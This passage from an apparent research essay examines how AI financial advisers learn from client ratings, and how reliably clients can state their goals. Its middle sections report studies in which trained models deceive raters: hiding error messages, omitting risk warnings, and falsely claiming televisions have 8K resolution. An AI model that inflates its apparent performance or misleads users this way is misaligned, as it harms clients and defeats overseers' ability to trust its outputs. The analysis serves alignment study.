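| Without the interview summary | 0.11 |
| With the summary | 0.31 |
| With the summary, after a successful interview | 0.48 |
| With the summary, after a failed interview | −0.23 |
| Extroverted persona | 0.12 |
| Conscientious persona | 0.26 |

Participants also rated each adviser on seven scales, with statements such as "The advisor understands my needs." They rated the versions with and without the summary about the same, and the only significant difference was that they thought the one with the summary provided more financial knowledge. They felt more emotional trust in the extroverted persona and were more willing to use it, although its users did worse at ranking the stocks.

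The sample is small, so some of these findings are weaker than others. If people ranked the four stocks at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.58, so with about thirty people using each version, chance would typically move an average by 0.1. The gap between the two personas could easily be chance. Judging from the averages, about a quarter of the interviews failed, or roughly seven, which is too few to be sure that a failed interview is worse than none. The gap between successful and failed interviews is harder to attribute to chance, but the adviser may not have caused all of it, because someone who confuses growth stocks with value stocks will spoil the interview and probably rank the stocks badly too. With so few people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

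The participants also had assigned goals and no money at stake. The experts' answer key mostly covered preferences about stocks, and every option was a single company's shares. In the slides' sample conversation, a client says they are saving to buy a house in perhaps five years, and the adviser then discusses Amazon. A better adviser might have questioned whether the client should buy individual stocks at all, but the study had no way to reward that.

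A current model would probably invent fewer preferences than Llama 3.1 8B did. That would improve the advice but would not by itself make clients better at judging it.

### When the recommendation stays the same

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) report a larger experiment in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. They showed 285 American adults advice on money decisions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The recommendations, facts, figures and main reasoning stayed the same across styles. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a false one and some saw none.

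Style had the broadest effect on how people judged the message and its safety. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants ranked all three styles, they liked the expert style best, even without labels. The recommendation was the same in every style, so these preferences don't show which recommendation suits the person.

Style, the labels and the type of decision together explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in perceived quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice, so style was not the main reason that ratings differed. But policy training magnifies small preferences, as it did with the 60/40 split over cash. If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise identical answers 55 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the warmer answer 0.2 higher. With the same settings as in the cash example, the trained model then gives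 the warmer answer 88 percent of the time.

If raters barely notice whether advice fits the client's goal, as in Takayanagi and colleagues' study, training on their ratings pushes the model only weakly towards advice that fits better and strongly towards a pleasant manner.

### Training on what the rater can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a model learns from a rater who sees only part of what matters. They assume one rater with fixed values, so the problem is separate from the mixture of hidden goals that produces the Borda ranking. The rater sees an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the true situation s, and judges by the value she expects:

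apparent value of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

G(s) is the true value of situation s. Standard training assumes that ratings reflect G, but it raises the apparent value instead. Three made-up answers to the client who wants a house in two years show what can go wrong.

| Answer | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, with a short explanation | 10 | 6 |
| Shares, with no mention of possible losses | 0 | 7 |
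| Cash, with twenty pages of projections | 9 | 8 |

The client reads the answer about shares and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that shares suit her, so she values the answer at 7. If the model can give only the first two answers, training favours shares. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the model looks better than the best policy because it makes the rater overestimate how well it performs. The term applies whether or not the model intends this.

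If the model can also give the third answer, training favours that one. The projections reassure the client, so she underestimates the advice by 1 point instead of 4, but they take time to read, which makes the answer slightly worse. This is overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to make a better impression. The paper proves that, when each situation always produces the same observation, if training favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

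The researchers checked the theory in small simulations of an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent learned to hide error messages when the rater wasn't suspicious enough of an empty log, and the level of suspicion at which this behavior changed matched the theory's prediction. By the same logic, ratings from clients who treat a missing risk warning as a bad sign would be less likely to teach an advisory model to omit it.

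A developer who knows what the rater believes can correct for those beliefs in training. In four test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. For financial advice, the developer would need to know what each client believes about markets. Even then, if two situations always look the same to the client, her ratings can reveal only their average value. For example, if she never learns whether a fund charges 0.1 or 1.5 percent a year, the model can't learn from her ratings to recommend the cheaper one.

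The theory also doesn't cover cases in which the model itself reports the outcome. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and tells her they are growing when they aren't.

### Rating the advice after its consequences

An alternative is to show the rater the outcome before she rates. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated consequences. A user talks to the advisory model and makes a decision, a world model simulates the result, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing that result. An adviser can get a higher immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but it gains much less from this if the rater sees the outcome first.

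The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A language model played the customer and the rater during training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and the true score fell. The trained chatbot claimed, for instance, that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

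The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
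| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between customers' immediate ratings and how well their purchases served them, though they did find one for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be least useful for checking a model trained on them.

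Doing the same for investments is harder. The participants could check a television's features, such as 8K resolution, against a written requirement, but an investment can turn out well by luck. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points a year more than cash on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 16 percent. Over two years, shares would beat cash about 64 percent of the time. If raters each saw one simulated future and preferred whichever choice left more money, they would mostly choose shares, and the model would learn to recommend shares for a house deposit. The developer would do better to show raters many simulated futures at once, including how often the client couldn't pay the deposit.

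*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that people may be less easily misled by a lucky result. It argues that evaluators also consider how a decision could have turned out, and often prefer one that would have done well across the plausible alternatives, even if its actual result was lower. After a good year for shares, a client who thinks this way might still approve of the advice to hold cash, but only if she knew how much shares could have lost in a bad year.

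Simulation also depends on the world model. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't reward the adviser for misleading the user, because the adviser's answer doesn't influence those errors. But if the world model is too optimistic about shares, training will still favour recommending too many of them, even if the adviser describes them honestly.

### Waiting for real returns

Real returns avoid the errors of a simulator, but they are a very weak signal. Suppose one recommendation earns 2 percentage points a year more than another on average, and the yearly difference between them has a standard deviation of 16 points. After n years, the standard error of the average difference is 16/√n. The 2-point advantage equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

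n = (2 × 16 / 2)² = 256 years

Even after 256 years, the measured difference would pass that threshold only about half the time. Following 256 clients for one year would not provide the same evidence, because the same market moves all their investments together. The wait is shorter if the two portfolios hold nearly the same investments. For example, it is 16 years if the difference between their returns varies by only 4 points a year. The adviser can look up a difference in fees without waiting.

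Higher returns also don't show that the advice served the client's goal. Shares may well earn more than cash over 256 years, but the client needs the deposit in two years.

Outcomes can be more useful when many cases share a measurable goal. In *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the software company Intuit to advise businesses on raising gross profit. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked each recommendation for safety and then rated it on ten criteria, such as whether it cited a number from the accounts and acknowledged its main risk. The researchers separately matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions and used past business records to estimate how that action affected gross-profit growth.

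The trained model ranked first of six on both the rater's scores and estimated profit. Before training, it ranked last on the rater's scores but second on estimated profit, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked third on the rater's scores but last on estimated profit. The profit estimates could be wrong, since businesses that took an action may differ from the others in ways the records don't show. Still, the disagreement between the two rankings gives a developer a reason to examine the rater's criteria, which the ratings alone would not have done.

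### Choosing a rater

A developer who can't wait for outcomes has to choose whose judgement to train on.

| Rater | Goal the rater judges by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Her own | Often can't tell whether the advice serves it |
| Annotator playing a client | A written profile | Has the same difficulty, and may fill gaps in the profile with her own goals |
| Professional | Whatever the client or developer provides | May share the industry's mistakes |
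| Model | Whatever the developer writes down | May reward features of the text that don't improve the advice |

Professionals know more about investments, but their judgement is not neutral. Reuter and Schoar describe a study of Canadian advisers who bought the same expensive, actively managed funds for themselves as for their clients, and whose own portfolios did just as badly as their clients'. These advisers would presumably have rated such advice highly in good faith. Another study, using the larger dataset these advisers came from, found that moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th raised the share of a client's money in risky investments by 20 percentage points. A developer who hires one professional to rate answers may therefore train the model on that person's habits. Having several professionals judge the same written case would at least show where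 they disagree.

A model can rate far more answers than professionals can, and the developer can give it the client's goal. *Fund2Persona* (2026) uses a user simulator, a model that plays the client from a written profile. A second model receives the same profile and two conversations, and chooses the one with the better-fitting advice. It is instructed to penalise an adviser who changes the investor's objective. The profile supplies the missing goal in simulated conversations, but developers don't have such a profile for a real client.

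Judging advice by the client's eventual decision instead of her rating has a similar weakness, because matching a choice doesn't show that the choice was good. In *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a test of investment recommendations, a model trained on financial text matched users' actual choices well but agreed less with rankings based on expert principles. *Conv-FinRe* interprets this as the pragmatism of a seasoned adviser, but the model could equally have learned to repeat investors' mistakes.

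Clients are better placed to judge whether they can follow an explanation than whether advice served their goals. *Human Preference Alignment in Financial Advice*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, collected people's ratings of the clarity of real financial product descriptions. The researchers created 25,000 variations of the descriptions and used a clarity classifier as a reward model. They found that clarity depended on both the writing and the reader, and that using the preference signals made the descriptions easier to understand.

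A clarity rating measures whether a description seems clear to its reader, not whether she understood it correctly or whether the product suits her. Checking her understanding would take a question such as "How much could you lose in a bad year?" A share fund can be described perfectly clearly and still be a poor place for a deposit she needs in two years. But a clear description can help her notice the mismatch if it states the possible loss.

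The client can also check whether the model has understood her goal. In Takayanagi and colleagues' study, the model summarized each investor's preferences before giving advice. The participant who wanted aggressive growth could have corrected a summary that described him as cautious, even if he knew nothing about dividend stocks. The participant who mixed up growth and value stocks might have approved a wrong summary unless it was written in ordinary words.

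## Can clients say what their goals are?

A client can correct a wrong summary of her goal only if she can tell what the goal is. Her own account may be wrong for three reasons. She may answer hastily or according to her mood, and would answer differently next month. She may leave out a goal that she would recognise at once if someone mentioned it. Or she may not have formed a goal yet, and may partly form one in answering the question. Averaging several answers reduces the noise from haste and mood, but doesn't recover a goal that she forgets every time. A list of common goals helps a forgetful client, but it may push an undecided one towards whatever is on the list.

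### Asking the same people twice

Researchers measure noise by asking the same people the same question twice and checking how closely their answers agree, which is called the question's retest reliability. In finance, the best data are on stated risk tolerance. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) calculated retest figures from two public datasets in *Same Person, Different Advice*.

The larger dataset comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, for which the US Federal Reserve interviewed households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, interviewers asked how much financial risk people were willing to take when they saved or invested, with four possible answers ranging from no risk to substantial risk for substantial returns. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, the correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 0 means the first answer was no guide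 to the second and 1 means everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Forty-one percent chose a different answer the second time, though only 7.5 percent moved by two or more levels.

The Basel-Berlin Risk Study had people rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and asked some of them again six months later. For the 109 people retested in Berlin, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points, and one in six by at least three. Including the people retested in Basel raises the correlation to 0.57.

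Some of these changes may be real. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two American interviews, and someone who lost a job in it had good reason to become more cautious. The average answer hardly moved (from 1.72 to 1.83, where 4 is the most willing to take risks), so there was no general shift towards caution. But some people may have become bolder while others became more cautious.

The six-month retest gives a rough idea of how much of the two-year change was noise. If the answers have a variance of 1 on each occasion, the difference between a person's two answers has a variance of 2 × (1 − correlation), or 1.06 in the American survey. If the question's short-term reliability is 0.57, noise alone would produce a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.86, about 80 percent of the total. The Basel-Berlin researchers found an average retest correlation of 0.68 across their stated measures of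 risk-taking, which would lower the share to 60 percent. Bakshi and colleagues therefore attribute 60 to 80 percent of the variance to noise and the rest to real change. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different scales in different countries, and some people's attitudes may have changed within six months.

Younger people changed their answers more often. Among households with at least $5,000 in financial assets, 53 percent of those under 40 gave a different answer the second time, compared with 34 percent of those aged 60 or over. Younger people's circumstances also change more, so this doesn't prove that they answer more carelessly.

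Neither retest asked people again what their money was for. A client's goal and its date may change less than their feelings about risk, because a client saving for a house will probably still remember that goal at the next interview.

### How much weight one answer deserves

An adviser who knows that an answer is noisy shouldn't ignore it, but shouldn't take it at face value either. Classical test theory, the statistics behind school and psychological tests, gives a formula for the weight. It treats the answer x as the client's true attitude t plus random noise e:

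x = t + e

The reliability of an answer, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. If attitudes stay the same and the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, ρ equals the retest correlation, because the two answers share only the attitude.

The adviser also knows some facts about the client. In the American survey, age, education, income and wealth together predict 21 percent of the variation in answers, a share called R². Suppose the variation in answers adds up to 100 units. With a reliability of 0.47, true attitudes account for 47 units and noise for 53. The facts predict 21 units, all of which belong to the attitude, since facts can't predict random noise. That leaves 79 units of variation that the facts don't predict, and only 47 − 21 = 26 of those reflect the attitude. So if a client's answer differs from what her facts predict, the adviser should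 believe about a third of the difference:

weight = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / 0.79 = 0.33

best estimate = prediction from facts + weight × (answer − prediction from facts)

If the facts about a client predict 2 on the four-level scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. Bakshi and colleagues report that advisory models react much more strongly than this when a client's answer changes.

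The weight depends heavily on the reliability. It rises to 0.46 with a reliability of 0.57, and to 0.59 with a reliability of 0.68. If the adviser has no useful facts, R² is zero and the weight equals the reliability. The formula assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and circumstances, and that the four answers are evenly spaced. Without the even-spacing assumption, Bakshi and colleagues got a weight of 0.40.

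The same reasoning applies to goals that don't lie on a scale. Suppose the client with $60,000 says that the money is for retirement, and clients like her name the wrong goal one time in four. Before she answered, the probability that she was saving for a house was 0.6. It is now

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33

The balanced fund is the best recommendation when this probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the adviser should still recommend it, even though the client has just said the money is for retirement. If she had said it was for a house, the probability would have risen to 0.82 and the adviser should have recommended cash.

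Many clients would object to this, with some justification, because their willingness to take risk is theirs to state. Suppose a 30-year-old with a good salary says that she won't accept any loss. The formula moves her answer towards what other people of her age and income say. If she ticked the wrong box, this corrects a mistake, but if she meant it, the adviser has overruled her. Bakshi and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from one answer which has happened.

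More answers from the client would reduce the noise without overruling her. If she answers three questions that measure the same attitude equally well, averaging them keeps the 47 units of attitude and cuts the noise from 53 units to 53/3, or about 18. The reliability of the average is then 47/(47 + 18), or about 0.73. The general version, for k questions, is the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = (3 × 0.47) / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73

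The weight on the client's own answers rises from 0.33 to about 0.6. An adviser would need to ask about ten such questions to reach a reliability of 0.9.

The formula works only if the errors in the different answers are unrelated. A client who answers the same question three times in one sitting will remember what she said, and a bad mood will affect all three answers. Rewording the question each time avoids the memory problem, but her mood will still affect every answer. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that an adviser with returning clients should keep each client's past answers and average them. This also addresses the effect of mood, although the average will be slow to reflect a real change of mind.

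### Goals that clients leave out

Clients also fail to mention things that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how completely people can list what they want from an important decision. Participants wrote down every objective they could think of. They then saw a list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which ticked items matched something they had already written.

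In the first study, 62 business students listed their objectives for choosing a business school, a decision they had all made recently. They ticked an average of 13.6 items on the master list but had listed only 6.0 of them themselves. In the second study, 70 executive students ranked their ten most important objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. For 35 percent of them, the most important objective was one they had left off their own list.

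The students in the third study were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. The 28 who finished still left out more than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the objectives they had left out 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ones they had listed 7.4.

Ticking a sensible-looking item is easier than thinking of one, so some of the "missed" objectives may not have mattered much. Bond and colleagues checked for this by adding an objective that no student had mentioned to the final ratings. Students gave it only 2.9, so they weren't rating everything highly. A more serious problem is that the items overlap. The internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who wrote down only one of them hasn't overlooked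 much. The count of missed objectives therefore probably overstates how much a decision would change. But Bond and colleagues also noticed that students were generous when matching items to their own lists, which makes those lists look more complete than they were.

Sin, Murphy and Lamas (2019), then at the investment research company Morningstar, ran a similar test with financial goals. They surveyed American adults who had not retired, drawn from a nationally representative panel. Each person named and ranked their top three investment goals. The researchers mixed these with a master list of 17 common goals, such as buying a house, retiring early and paying for future medical expenses, and the person then ranked the combined list. Dropping incomplete, very slow or frivolous responses left 307 people.

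About 26 percent of participants ended up with a different top goal, and 73 percent changed at least one of their top three. Sin and colleagues didn't count changes in wording, such as "retirement" becoming "to retire early". Some of the changes made a vague goal more specific. Among people who changed their top goal, 27 percent had started with something like "grow wealth" or "save more", which gives an adviser little idea of when they will need the money.

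Others changed to a goal that would call for different investments. Ten people dropped buying a house as their top goal, and two of them replaced it with feeling secure about their finances now. Of the fifteen who dropped retirement, three switched to buying a house. An adviser who relied on those three people's first answers would have given them the thirty-year recommendation for money they might need within a few years.

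The study doesn't show how much of this change was due to the list. Nobody ranked their goals a second time without seeing it, so some people might have changed their answers anyway, as people do in the retests. Ordinary noise is probably a smaller part of the change than it would be after two years, because the typical participant finished the whole task in under nine minutes and could easily remember their first answers. Sin and colleagues also assume that the second answer is closer to what people really want, which can't be tested with their data. No one in the study was deciding what to do with real money.

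### Open questions and prompted lists

The obvious remedy is to prompt the client, but some prompts work much better than others. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked business students to list their objectives for choosing a school on one of three forms. One had only blank lines, one had category headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits", and one started with four sample objectives. The 158 students who completed the study then went through the master list as before.

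| Form | Objectives listed | Objectives missed, then ticked on the master list |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Category headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four sample objectives | 10.5 (adjusted for the samples) | 10.8 |

Students who saw sample objectives missed more objectives than students who got no help. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, which may have kept students focused on those topics. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, where seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Category headings led students to write more objectives, but the students missed just as many items on the master list, so they were probably splitting the same concerns into narrower ones.

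A second attempt worked better if students believed they had left something out. In another study, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and could then add more. Students who were only asked to review their lists added 0.55 on average. Others first read that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt, and they added 2.77. When the researchers also asked for at least nine more, students added 4.87.

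Students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), which Bond and colleagues take as evidence that the additions weren't just trivial. But the instructions had told students that the objectives people miss are just as important to them as the ones they list, and this may have influenced some students' ratings.

These results suggest that an advisory model should start with an open question, then tell the client that most people leave out important goals and ask for more, and show a list only at the end. *Mining for Goals*, by Murphy, Lamas and Sin, recommends much the same order to human advisers. On its worksheet, the client first writes down three goals in private, then ticks up to five on a master list, and finally chooses three from the two sets combined. The worksheet presents the result as a way to start a conversation rather than a definitive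 answer.

"Is there anything else?" is close to the request that produced 0.55 extra objectives. If this is the only follow-up question, a client's "no" is little evidence that their list is complete.

### Goals that clients have not formed

Prompts can help a client find a goal that she already has. But in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment suggesting that she may sometimes not have one. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet, but many of them put a higher price on the second. If they had a fixed ranking of the bets, they should have favored the same one both times.

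The usual explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so setting one makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about the odds. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever method the question suggests, instead of recalling one they already hold. A client who has never compared a house with a pension might do the same. The client might think of the house if an adviser asks about dates, because it is closer, and of retirement if the adviser asks about amounts, because it costs more.

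Much of the theory of AI assistants assumes that the human knows what she wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the standard set-up, the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one utility function. Only the human knows this function, and the machine has to learn it from her choices.

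An objection to this set-up is that people don't have complete utility functions. Suppose a client says she wants growth, and when the adviser asks whether she is sure, she says yes. If she knows her true goal, the adviser has nothing more to ask and should pursue growth as far as possible. But her preferences may be clear only for familiar situations, in which growing savings also make her feel secure and leave her free to spend the money. Her "yes" then doesn't settle what she would want when growth conflicts with security or access to her money. The adviser should describe such a case, for instance by asking whether she would still want growth if it meant she couldn't use the money when the right house came up for sale. Assuming that she knows her true goal does little harm in routine matters, but it can do serious harm if a model pursues the stated goal to an extreme.

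Even after careful thought, a client may be unable to rank her options. Economists call preferences complete if, for any two options, a person prefers one or finds them equally good. Preferences are incomplete if neither is true for some pair. A small bonus can help show whether someone finds two options equally good or can't rank them. Suppose the client can't choose between a house in two years and a better retirement, and someone offers to add $500 to the retirement plan. If she found the two options equally good, the $500 would make her choose the better retirement. Many people would find the choice just as hard as before, which means they don't regard the options as equally good, even though they prefer neither.

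A reward model cannot represent this. If it expresses "can't choose" as equal scores, it needs

r(house) = r(retirement)
r(house) = r(retirement + $500)
r(retirement + $500) > r(retirement)

The first two lines imply that the $500 is worth nothing, which contradicts the third.

Preference feedback usually hides the problem, because raters must pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the machine, since she may choose at random and reverse her choice another time. She would also look like a noisy respondent in a retest. Averaging her answers wouldn't help, because it would give a 50/50 split, which an adviser could easily mistake for indifference even if she cares very much which she gets. A form that lets her decline to choose should separate "I don't mind" from "I can't compare these".

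### Questions that shape their answers

Some goals are more settled than this. In the American retest, 59 percent of people gave the same answer after two years and a financial crisis, and about four in five of the others moved by only one level. In the Morningstar study, about three-quarters of people kept their top goal after seeing the list. Murphy and colleagues report that only 16 percent of those who had put retirement first changed it. The three forms in Bond and colleagues' later study affected how many objectives students listed, but the number they finally ticked as relevant did not differ significantly between forms.

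Sin and colleagues also compared two ways of ranking the 17 goals, with a different group of people for each. One group ranked the whole list. The other saw four goals at a time, picked the most and least important, and repeated this 25 times. The groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.89, with the same three goals at the top and the same three at the bottom. This is good evidence that Americans as a whole have stable priorities, but weaker evidence about any one client, since nobody ranked the goals both ways and individual differences tend to cancel out in an average.

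The ranking method changed the order of goals in the middle of the list. "To go on a dream vacation" came seventh when people ordered the whole list and fourteenth when they compared four goals at a time, while "To care for my aging parents" rose from fourteenth to ninth. If a client could afford only the first ten goals, an adviser using the first ranking would fund the vacation but not the parents' care, and one using the second would do the reverse.

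What a list leaves out also influences people. About 15 percent of the people in the Morningstar study named paying off debt as an investment goal, but it was not one of the 17 goals on the master list. Those who had written it down still saw it in their combined list, while everyone else was reminded of holidays but not of debt. Sin and colleagues regard paying off debt as a misconception about what investing is for, and an adviser might agree, but leaving it off for that reason makes the list partly advice. A company that earns fees on investments would also have a reason to leave debt off.

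A question can affect a client's answer in different ways, and these call for different responses. If she sees "to pay for future medical expenses" on a list of goals and remembers an operation she will need next year, the list has improved her answer, and she could explain why. If she ranks a holiday above her parents' care only because of the ranking method, the ranking isn't evidence that the holiday matters more to her. If she had no view until the adviser asked, the adviser has no earlier preference to compare her answer with, and can only check whether she stands by it after thinking about it in other ways.

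An adviser can check an important goal by asking about it in two ways, for example by having the client rank her goals and later asking which one she would give up if money ran short. If the answers agree, the adviser can be more confident that the goal is settled. If they conflict, the adviser can show her both answers and ask her to resolve the conflict. A single score or an average would have hidden that conflict from her. A developer who stores the answer as training data should also store the question, including any list the client saw.

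A client who still can't decide whether to put her $60,000 toward a house or retirement can keep it in cash for a year. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than cash on average, waiting costs her an expected $2,400, and she still has the deposit if she chooses the house.

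## Can a model infer goals from a client's behaviour?

A client may find it hard to say how much risk she wants, but her accounts show what she owns and what she has bought and sold. A model with access to them has evidence that doesn't depend on her answers. Inverse optimisation is a method for inferring goals from such choices. It assumes that the client chose her portfolio well by her own standards, and looks for the goals that would make it the best choice. This reverses the ordinary portfolio program, which starts with an investor's goals and looks for the best portfolio.

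The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes how planners and automated advisers could use inverse optimization to learn an investor's attitude to risk. One application, *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (2020), estimates risk preferences from mutual fund portfolios, on the stated assumption that investors are rational and choose nearly optimally. That assumption is more plausible for professional fund managers than for people who need advice.

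### Working back from a portfolio

In 1969, the economist Robert Merton published a rule for dividing money between shares and a safe asset:

share in stocks = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more a year the investor expects from shares than from the safe asset, and the variance is the square of the volatility. Risk aversion is a number that describes how much she dislikes uncertainty about her wealth. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 1 percent of her wealth to avoid an even bet on gaining or losing 10 percent of it. Inverse optimisation turns the rule around:

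risk aversion = expected excess return / (share in stocks × variance)

Suppose a client holds half her money in shares, which have a volatility of 16 percent. The risk aversion implied by that holding depends on what she expects shares to earn.

| Excess return she expects | Implied risk aversion | Share in stocks that suits her if the true figure is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 100% |
| 4% | 3.1 | 50% |
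| 6% | 4.7 | 33% |

A client who tolerates risk but expects low returns can hold the same portfolio as a cautious client who expects high returns, so the portfolio alone doesn't show which client is which. An adviser who is confident in the 4 percent forecast should tell the first client to double her shares and the second to sell a third of them.

If the adviser assumes that the client shares the 4 percent forecast, the method gives a risk aversion of 3.1. Putting that number back into Merton's rule gives 50 percent in shares, which she already has. The estimate becomes useful only when something changes. For example, if volatility rose to 20 percent, the same client should hold 32 percent in shares.

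Merton's rule also has no term for the date when she needs the money. Under its assumptions, which include steady average returns and no income from work, the best share is the same whether she needs the money in two years or thirty. Inverse optimisation can recover only the goals that the researcher's model of good investing contains, so with this rule it could not distinguish someone saving for a house from someone saving for retirement.

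### Asking what the client expects

An adviser could try to separate a client's beliefs from her goals by asking what she expects shares to earn. However, people act on their expectations less strongly than Merton's rule predicts. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) matched wealthy individual investors' survey answers with their holdings. In an earlier version of the paper, investors who expected shares to earn 1 percentage point more held only about 0.7 points more of their portfolio in them. With a risk aversion of 3.1, Merton's rule predicts a difference of 12.5 points. According to slides by Stroebel, a co-author, the response reached 4.8 points for confident investors who traded often, paid close attention and used tax-advantaged accounts.

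This weak response can make clients appear to differ in risk aversion when they don't. Suppose two clients have the same goals, but one expects a 2 percent return and holds 50 percent in shares, while the other expects 6 percent and holds 53 percent. An adviser who enters both clients' answers into the formula gets a risk aversion of 1.6 for the first and 4.4 for the second. The second client would be rated much more cautious, although she holds slightly more in shares.

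Egan, Mackay and Yang, in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios*, studied American 401(k) retirement plans from 2009 to 2019. They estimate that differences in investors' expectations explain twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion do. The estimate depends on their model, because they inferred expectations from the holdings rather than asking investors. Still, it suggests that an adviser who attributes a client's portfolio to their attitude to risk would often be seeing the effect of their expectations instead.

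Portfolios contain some information about goals. In the survey *What Matters to Individual Investors?*, 48 percent of employed respondents said the time left until retirement was very or extremely important in determining their current share of stocks. Thirty-six percent of all respondents said the same about the time until a large expense other than retirement. But an adviser who sees a cautious portfolio can't tell whether its owner expects such an expense or dislikes risk.

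### Portfolios that clients didn't choose

A client may also not have chosen her portfolio. In many 401(k) plans, the employer picks a default investment for employees who don't choose one. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) uses records from more than 600 plans to study what happened when employers changed the default. Employees who joined just after the change were placed by default in a target date fund, which holds a substantial amount in shares. Those who joined just before it either were placed in a money market fund, which holds none, or had to sign up for the plan themselves.

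The employees on either side of the change should have had similar goals, but their portfolios differed. More than 90 percent of those who started with shares kept some, and only 5 percent chose to get rid of them. Among those who started in the money market fund, 42 percent moved into shares within a year. Choukhmane and de Silva conclude that between 42 and 95 percent of employees prefer to own some shares. With further assumptions about the people who never made a choice, they estimate 94 percent.

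The researchers then fitted a model of saving over a lifetime to these choices. When they left out the effort of changing a portfolio, they estimated a risk aversion of 19 for employees who had to sign up and about 2 for those who started with shares. Someone with a risk aversion of 19 would give up 6.6 percent of her wealth to avoid the bet described above, while someone with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 1 percent. But the groups differed mainly in the default their employer had set. When the researchers included a cost of about $156 for changing the portfolio, a single risk aversion of 2.54 fitted both groups.

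An adviser who sees only one client's account can't make this comparison, but the transaction history may show whether the client ever changed the default. Choukhmane and de Silva give active choices more weight than passive ones as evidence of what people want. But their results apply to moderate-income employees' retirement accounts, and an active choice in a retirement account is still weak evidence of what a client wants for money she is saving to buy a house.

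Inertia also affects portfolios that clients chose. If a client puts half her money in shares and they fall by 30 percent, shares make up 41 percent of what she has left. With the 4 percent forecast, her implied risk aversion rises from 3.1 to 3.8, although she has not traded.

If a client sells all her shares after the market falls, she has made an active choice, but perhaps in a panic. Merton's rule can explain a portfolio without shares only if she expects no extra return from them or is infinitely averse to risk. She may regret the sale within a month, or she may have discovered that she can't live with losses. She may also have lost her job and needed the cash. Her account shows the same sale in each case. If she buys the shares back, panic becomes a more likely explanation, but if she leaves the money in cash, she may just not have got round to reinvesting it.

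### Why more behaviour doesn't settle the question

Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how she turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions. They call the second part the planner. It includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes, so that

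planner(goals) = behaviour

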